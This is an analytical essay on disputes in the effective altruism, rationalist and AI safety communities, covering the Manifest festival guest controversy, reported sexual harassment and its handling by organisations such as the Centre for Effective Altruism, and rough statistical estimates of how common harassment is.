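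Critics also made mistakes about the evidence. The forecaster accused Hanania of thinking that they/them pronouns are worse than genocide, citing his essay "Why Do I Hate Pronouns More Than Genocide?". Hanania calls his own reaction deranged there and asks why people get angrier about small things close to home. The forecaster admitted the error and apologised, but still wanted nothing to do with Hanania. When others tested the rule on examples from the left, an old sermon by a well-known broadcaster and a pro-Palestinian slogan, they couldn't agree on whether those were as bad.

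These are good reasons to be careful about banning people, but much weaker reasons to invite them. Manifest had already been selective in choosing 57 people to honour, and nobody is entitled to a special badge and a private dinner. The organisers could have sold Hanania an ordinary ticket and kept his name off the website, roughly as one commenter suggested. That would have met much of the objection without a blacklist, though it wouldn't have satisfied people who didn't want to share a campus with him at all.

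Another proposal was to separate beliefs that are merely unpopular from beliefs that demean some of the guests. A defence of nuclear power, for example, can annoy people without demeaning them. The distinction is clear enough for Hanania's old articles but much less clear for Anomaly's talk, since some disabled people regard embryo screening as an insult and many would-be parents regard it as medicine. An organiser could handle such cases by asking whether the speaker knows the subject and treats opponents decently, though this takes judgement, as does the rest of choosing speakers.

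### Manifest in 2025 and 2026

The festival returned in June 2025 with a partly different guest list. Manifold and Manifund put Hanson among their 16 main guests and listed Hanania and Hsu further down, under people with "good odds" of coming. Anomaly, Khan, Chau and the Collinses were on neither list. Hanson was the only contested guest with a session in Manifest's preview of the programme, though the full timetable was longer, and the guest list doesn't show who actually came. Still, the organisers gave the contested guests less prominence than the year before, but didn't break with Hanania, the most disputed of them.

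The dispute may not be why the organisers invited different people. David Chee had become head organiser and Chen was now an adviser, and new organisers tend to invite different people. The 2026 announcement comes closer to answering the critics. Manifest promised "well-curated attendees" and "clear community guidelines", and asked readers to help find "thoughtful, kind" people, though anyone could still buy a ticket. The organisers presented these as things guests had said they valued and didn't mention 2024.

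Attendance doesn't seem to have collapsed. Chen put the 2024 crowd at about 600, and the organisers expected 500 to 650 in 2026. But the total could stay steady even if the forecaster and others like them never came back, because new people could replace them.

Some effective altruists wanted their movement to keep its distance from the rationalists altogether. One who had spent more than six years in New York said the two communities were further apart there than in the Bay Area, which made effective altruism more welcoming. A member of Lightcone's staff asked whether people were supposed to distance themselves from the venue, the company Manifold, the festival, or everyone who reads LessWrong.

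No major effective altruism organisation seems to have issued a statement about Manifest. Critics had to quote an earlier one, in which the Centre for Effective Altruism condemned a racist email by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The organisations had less reason to distance themselves from Manifest, since it wasn't an effective altruism event and, as far as one forum commenter knew, received no money from the movement's funders. Their staff didn't boycott it either. Joe Carlsmith, one of the kind people Chen had invited for balance, was a main guest again in 2025, and the website listed his employer as Open Philanthropy.

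## Sexual harassment, private parties and the handling of complaints

Much of the sexual harassment that women have reported took place at dinners and parties and in group houses around these events. Nobody has the kind of control over these settings that Manifest's organisers had over the names on their website. The reports range from lawyers' findings to gossip on social media.

### When colleagues are also friends and landlords

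A newcomer to AI safety in Berkeley may rent a room from a man who advises a grantmaker, work with his friends and meet his girlfriend at a workshop. If he propositions her, she may feel pressured even without a threat if she suspects that he will speak less warmly of her afterwards, because employers in the field rely on the word of people they know. In an ordinary company, a woman whose manager propositions her can complain to human resources, and her landlord, friends and next employer probably don't know him.

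Complaining can harm a woman more than refusing an advance, because a complaint forces mutual friends to take sides. It is also unclear who should handle the complaint. Her employer can decline to act because the incident happened at a party, and the host can decline because he employs neither person involved. Future Perfect's *Why effective altruism struggles on sexual misconduct* (2023) explains that even the Centre for Effective Altruism, whose job is to look after the movement, has authority over only part of it. The Centre can ban someone from its own conferences but not from a private dinner nearby.

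The AI researcher Sonia Joseph knew San Francisco's start-up scene through its shared houses. In *CNC, LSD, and AGI* (2024), she writes that a party there often brings together colleagues, possible investors and possible future colleagues. She borrows the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's phrase for Hollywood, a "big, boundaryless workplace". Joseph thinks the people most at risk in such a place are those with the fewest connections, such as newcomers, immigrants and the young.

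A sense of mission can make people more willing to excuse bad behaviour. In *Reflecting On a Few Very, Very Strange Years*, Astrix (2026) argues that communities protect men whose work seems too important to lose. She takes the label "High Performer" from a 2017 essay by a former Uber engineer, whose managers had used it to explain why they wouldn't discipline her harasser. Someone who thinks a researcher may help prevent human extinction can claim that more is at stake than Uber's managers could. Astrix also gives a first-hand account of a sexual assault in 2022, but it concerns Vibecamp, a festival that grew out of a neighbouring Twitter scene, so it isn't evidence about LessOnline or Manifest.

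Close ties let women warn one another about a man quickly, and a newcomer may hear the warning from good friends before she meets him. But the warning won't reach newcomers without friends, and a man may never get the chance to answer a false rumour about him.

### The reports of 2023

In February 2023 TIME published accounts from seven women connected with effective altruism, who described misconduct ranging from harassment to sexual assault. The magazine interviewed more than 30 people in and around the movement. It checked the women's accounts with others involved and people they had told soon afterwards, and against messages and documents from the time. First-hand accounts with some corroboration are stronger evidence than rumour but weaker than an inquiry's findings. Many of the women stayed anonymous because a small number of people controlled the jobs they wanted.

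Keerthana Gopalakrishnan, who had volunteered at the movement's conferences, said that men at informal gatherings had tried three times in one year to persuade her to join polyamorous relationships. When she declined, they told her that monogamy was less enlightened. She wrote about the culture on the EA Forum in November 2022, and later took the post down after a commenter complained that it would "pollute the epistemic environment". Several of the women blamed polyamory for much of the problem, though TIME noted that many people, including many women, happily choose it. Polyamory does remove one common reason not to pursue a colleague, that one of the two already has a partner.

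Another woman described flying to Britain for a job interview that an influential man had arranged. She found she was expected to stay at his home, where he made a sexual remark to her. His role included steering promising students towards coveted jobs, so offending him could have harmed her job prospects well beyond that one interview.

TIME also described a shared house in San Francisco where about a third of the residents were effective altruists. A woman accused her former boyfriend, who helped run the house, of sexual misconduct. The woman who ran it with him said he had once climbed into her bed without her consent. He denied both allegations and said the first had surfaced months after a messy breakup. Both women went to the police.

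The residents used a shared document to discuss what to do. One wrote that between 1% and 10% of people have committed sexual assault, depending on the definition, and that the chance of living with such a person was therefore between 27% and 96%. The second range is correct for about 31 residents if each has the same probability *p* of having committed sexual assault, independently of the others. The chance that at least one has is then 1 − (1 − *p*)³¹.

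But the residents needed to know about one accused man rather than the house in general. The calculation in the document left out the accusation, which made a specific complaint look like a general fact about people. Suppose 5% of men have committed an assault, and a man who has is 20 times as likely to be accused as one who hasn't. By Bayes' theorem, an accusation then raises the odds that a man has committed an assault from 1 to 19 to 20 to 19, or slightly better than even. These figures are invented, and the breakup might justify a lower ratio and the second complaint a higher one.

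One of TIME's sources later wrote about her experiences under the name Lucretia, promising her story "without media distortions". She blamed Silicon Valley as well as effective altruism. Julia Wise, who handled complaints at the Centre for Effective Altruism, had asked TIME how anyone could tell a problem with the community from a problem with the Bay Area.

Bloomberg Businessweek followed in March 2023 with an article by Ellen Huet about the rationalists and AI safety researchers of the Bay Area. It drew partly on first-hand accounts from interviews with eight women, who said that harassment and abuse were common there. Joseph and Gopalakrishnan appear in both articles, so the counts of seven and eight women can't be added.

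The man who had arranged the job interview was a board member of the British arm of Effective Ventures, the pair of charities that then included the Centre. He resigned that February, and the boards hired the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills to investigate. In early 2024, Effective Ventures published the boards' finding that he had repeatedly expressed sexual or romantic interest in younger and less influential women, several of whom were upset by it. They also found that in at least one case he had kept trying to contact a woman after she asked him to stop. He said this last finding confused him, but he accepted that the overall picture was broadly accurate and apologised.

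The boards banned him for two years from all their events, jobs and shared offices, and required him to take training on sexual misconduct before returning. They also criticised the complaints team. Wise was his friend, and the team had no formal way of passing the case to someone else. Before some of the later incidents, she had told him that his behaviour was inappropriate, but she didn't alert the full boards until after the TIME article. The boards concluded that these mistakes were unintentional and disciplined nobody on the team. They withheld much of the evidence to protect the women's anonymity, so outsiders can't check many of the details.

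### A complaint inside the Centre

The clearest recent case arose in a workplace, the Centre for Effective Altruism, where Frances Lorenz helped to organise EA Global. In *CEA’s response to sexual harassment*, Lorenz (2026) reports that a colleague she calls "Riley" wrote a document in November 2024 that included a sexualised description of a rape she had suffered outside work. In it, he also speculated about her mental health and recalled asking her out twice. He sent it to the chief executive, the personnel department and three others. By the end of the case, at least 11 people in an organisation of about 50 had access to it.

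Lorenz learned of the document only because one recipient told her privately. The Centre's community health team, which handles complaints from the whole movement, tried to intervene, but she understood that the Centre had told it to leave a personnel matter alone. Nobody in charge took any protective steps for nine months, and she then made a formal complaint.

In October 2025 an outside lawyer concluded that Riley's conduct was harassment. Lorenz wanted the Centre to keep him away from EA Global for a time, since running it was her job and attending it was optional for him. The Centre told the two to avoid contact but kept inviting both to the same places. Its staff suggested separate walking routes through the office and assigned meal times. Lorenz resigned and appealed to the board.

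A second investigator found that the conduct was sexual harassment under Britain's Equality Act, and that the Centre hadn't taken reasonable steps to prevent it. British employers have had a specific legal duty to take such steps since October 2024, the month before Riley wrote the document. The investigator found that managers had failed to recognise the harassment at all, rather than recognising it and ignoring it, and he found this failure hard to understand.

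By the end of the appeal, Riley had left and the Centre had appointed an experienced personnel manager. The Centre paid Lorenz a settlement and agreed not to include a confidentiality clause. She can't tell whether the appeal or her plan to publish changed its mind. The chief executive apologised publicly and admitted that he was among those who had failed to act. He said that Riley had submitted the document as a complaint about a colleague, and that staff had concentrated on handling it confidentially. That explains why they kept quiet at first, but not why none of them separated the complaint from the material about Lorenz.

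Her account of the nine months is first-hand, while an inquiry found that the harassment took place and that the Centre failed to prevent it. The case also suggests that these problems don't come only from having no employer in charge, since the Centre had a personnel department, lawyers, a written policy and the movement's own specialists in complaints. It had revised that policy after an earlier case because of TIME's article.

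On 25 October 2026, Lorenz and two others asked people in AI safety to report harassment and discrimination to them. In *Discrimination in AI safety*, Lorenz (2026) introduces the other two as Sarah Gokhale, who runs events for Coefficient Giving, and Geetha, a doctoral student in biosecurity. Gokhale had left the Centre over its treatment of Lorenz. She writes that she witnesses harassment or discrimination in the field every week, but gives no details that would let anyone check this.

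The three organisers collect reports in confidential half-hour calls and accept second-hand reports only with evidence. Callers have to identify themselves to one of the organisers and can decide how widely their account is shared. The organisers will then propose minimum standards for reporting, support for victims, conflicts of interest in complaints, and codes of conduct at events and shared offices. They plan to ask Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and other funders to require the groups they support to meet these standards.

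Funders are a sensible choice because few other bodies can influence so many separate organisations. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, for example, could attach a condition to any grant to Lightcone, which could then include it in its rental contracts with tenants. But a group that fears losing its grant may prefer not to hear complaints. Funders would therefore need to check whether a grantee has a working procedure, and avoid rewarding it for receiving few reports.

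### A conference about sex and a quarrel about parties

That autumn Lighthaven, which rents its campus to all sorts of groups, hosted the second SlutCon, a conference where men practise flirting and talking to women about sex. In Air Mail's *Welcome to SlutCon* (2026), the reporter, who attended as press, counted about 100 men who had paid between $2,100 and $20,000, most of whom worked in technology or engineering. He also counted about 90 women who were there as volunteers or for a few hundred dollars.

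The event had many rules. Men had to pass an online quiz beforehand. They couldn't ask the women for contact details, and they had to ask before touching them. A green wristband meant a woman was open to flirting. Many of the women had six hours of training. These details come from a first-hand report, which gives no sign that the conference was a route into AI safety work.

People were arguing about SlutCon on social media before it ended. The objection most relevant to AI safety is that the campus also hosts professional events, including The Curve that October. A woman who comes for a policy conference may reasonably not want people to think of the place as somewhere to practise seduction. On the other hand, SlutCon had clear limits, and guests knew what it was before they paid. The incidents reported in TIME happened largely where people had come for something else and nobody had set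 limits.

The quarrel then moved to private sex parties. In October the independent AI researcher John Wentworth said he thinks better of AI safety experts who go to a particular series of parties, because going suggests they think freely. Guests at these parties agree in advance that a safe word, not "no", will end an encounter. On 16 November the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative news site, published *'Horrifying': Meet the Anthropic Researcher Behind Silicon Valley's 'Consensual Non-Consent' Orgies* (Sibarium, 2026), which reported that the parties put professional pressure on women in AI to attend.

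| Claim about the parties | Basis | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People from the AI industry have helped manage the company behind them | A 2023 filing with the state of California | Public record |
| Unusually many guests work at Anthropic or OpenAI | The parties "have been known to attract" them, with no count | Rumour |
| Women feel they must go in order to get ahead | Unnamed critics and unnamed women | Rumour |
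| Attendance can improve someone's professional standing | Wentworth's remark about his own judgement | First-hand, for one person |
| A guest was sexually assaulted | A woman's own published statement | First-hand account; no known inquiry |

Two days later Elizabeth Nolan Brown replied in Reason's *AI orgy gossip gets packaged as #MeToo* (2026). She found "not even a hint of evidence" that anyone at the AI companies had pressed female employees to go to the parties, or that people discussed them openly in the offices. She thought the Free Beacon had presented gossip about unusual but fairly standard sexual tastes as a story about women's careers. She pointed out that the Bay Area was known for sexual experiments long before it was known for AI.

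Brown is right about the companies. Wentworth is self-employed, and his remark doesn't amount to a hiring policy. But Joseph's 2024 argument doesn't depend on managers pressuring anyone. If people who attend these parties together later recommend one another for jobs, a woman who stays away is at a disadvantage even if everyone has been polite to her. Brown wrote that she would skip a sex party if she might meet colleagues there. Most people would probably do the same, so any professional advantage from attending would go to an unusual minority.

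Nobody has identified a job or a grant that came from one of these parties, so there is no direct evidence of such an advantage. Joseph says that some AI researchers attend but doesn't name any. She stresses that she doesn't object to what trusting adults do in private, but argues that the parties make people in the industry take real assault less seriously. That is possible, but she supports it mainly by comparison with old arguments about violent pornography.

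The most sweeping attack came on 23 October, when Gyges (2026) published *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California*. It says that the field's intellectual centre is a sex cult founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, and that everyone else in AI safety is in effect a smokescreen for it. The piece is polemical, and its opening argument shows only that Yudkowsky has had a great deal of influence. For example, Sam Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

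The evidence for a cult is much weaker. Gyges relies on a post by an OpenAI employee known as Roon, who used "sex cult" as an insult in September during a public argument about why AI companies ignore Yudkowsky's warnings. The post is rumour at best, and in the same exchange Roon called Yudkowsky a good man and one of the century's most powerful philosophers. Altman's praise doesn't support the claim either, since Yudkowsky has very little control over readers who found the companies he wants to shut down.

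The word "mostly" in the title makes a numerical claim that is almost certainly false, since far more people publish on AI safety than go to the rationalists' festivals. Calling the rest of the field a smokescreen makes the claim untestable, because any researcher with no ties to Berkeley then counts as part of the smokescreen. A few small groups on the rationalists' fringes did become dangerously controlling, but they were never the centre of the field.

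### How events deal with complaints

EA conferences appoint community contact people that anyone can bring a problem to. The contact person usually asks what the complainant wants, then may speak to the accused, restrict which events he can attend, or ban him. In a 2022 post that TIME quoted, Wise wrote that she wanted to act against bad behaviour, but also to avoid ruining someone's reputation over a distorted accusation and to give people a second or third chance. She compared the harm to the accused if a complaint was false with the harm to others if it was true.

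Let *p* be the chance that a complaint is accurate, *A* the harm a ban does to the accused if he is innocent, and *H* the harm it prevents if he is guilty. The ban is worthwhile when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*A*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *A*/(*A* + *H*). The organisers should therefore be more than 50% sure if the two harms are equal, and more than 25% sure if *H* is three times *A*. Missing a conference is a much smaller harm than going to prison, so an event can reasonably act on weaker evidence than a court. A public accusation does more damage than a quiet ban, so it needs stronger evidence.

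The formula depends on someone's estimate of *p*, and a friend of the accused is likely to estimate it too low. Since the Effective Ventures inquiry, two members of the complaints team write down their proposals separately in difficult cases before comparing them. The team also hands cases over more readily when a team member knows the people involved, and it checks monthly whether it is following its own rules. It was also developing a way to get outside opinions on complaints about anyone with power over the team.

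Other hosts don't know about quiet bans, so someone whom EA Global excludes can still buy a ticket to a festival unless its organisers have heard about him. Even the published ban on the board member applied only to EV's projects, which were about to become independent and set their own rules. Events could close this gap by sharing their ban lists, but one organiser's mistake would then exclude an innocent person from all of them.

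The festivals have fewer formal procedures for handling complaints. Manifest has promised guidelines and keeps a short list of unwelcome people, but the list helps only if somebody recognises a name. At a festival of 600 people where the organisers are friends with many of the guests, whoever receives a complaint will often know the person it is about.

NeurIPS, one of the largest academic AI conferences, draws well over 10,000 people. All participants must accept a code of conduct that covers the conference, its workshops and the social events it sponsors. Its organisers can warn people, expel them without a refund or bar them from future years. They can also report an incident to the offender's employer or funder. Reporting to an employer is useful in academia, where the employer is usually a university with its own disciplinary procedure and no connection to the conference. In AI safety,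 the employer may be a group of eight people who live with the accused. The NeurIPS code also doesn't cover private parties held near the conference, just as EA Global's doesn't cover private parties in Berkeley.

### How common harassment is

None of these reports shows whether harassment is more common in these circles than elsewhere. Wise told TIME that she had received roughly 20 complaints a year for seven years, ranging from uncomfortable comments to serious allegations. That would mean 40 incidents a year if people report half of them, or 400 if they report one in 20. The number of complaints could also rise because people have come to trust the complaints team. Nobody knows how many people belong to the movement, so the complaints can't be converted into a rate.

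In February 2023, *Plans for investigating and improving the experience of women* (Low, Oak and Grabowski 2023) announced a study by the Centre of how women, non-binary and trans people fared in effective altruism. The team carried out about 40 interviews and looked at existing survey data. It wrote a long internal document and shared recommendations with other organisations, but later said that bureaucratic obstacles had kept it from publishing a summary.

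That December the Centre's team also commissioned a survey mainly about sexual harassment and gender-related experiences. *Announcing Surveys on Community Health, Causes, and Harassment* (Moss, 2023) invited the movement to answer it. The results don't seem to be public, which is strange because the movement publishes even the cost of its conferences per new acquaintance. Without the results, both critics and defenders are arguing from anecdotes.

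Other professions have measured the problem better. In 2019 the American Economic Association published a survey of more than 9,000 current and former members, in which nearly 100 women said that a peer or colleague had sexually assaulted them. Most of the people invited didn't respond, and those with something to report may have been more likely to do so. But the survey gave economists a figure to debate, and they could repeat it later.

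The shortage of women would raise the risk to each of them even if the men behaved no worse than men elsewhere. If one man in 20 harassed one woman a year, a different woman each time, then in a group of 50 men and 50 women an average of 2.5 women, or 5%, would be harassed each year. With 70 men and 30 women, roughly the balance in effective altruism when TIME wrote about it, the figure would be 3.5 women, or 12%. With 85 men and 15 women, which is close to one guest's estimate for LessOnline in 2024, it would be 28% of the women. A woman who says she faces more harassment there than in other places and a man who says his friends are no worse than average could therefore both be right.

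Festivals could add a question about harassment to the anonymous feedback forms they already use, though one year's answers would be weak evidence. Suppose 90 women attend a festival, one in 20 suffers harassment, and 45 return the form. There is about a 10% chance that no form mentions it. Several festivals would have to ask the same question for a few years and combine their answers. EA Global, which is much larger, could learn more from a single conference.
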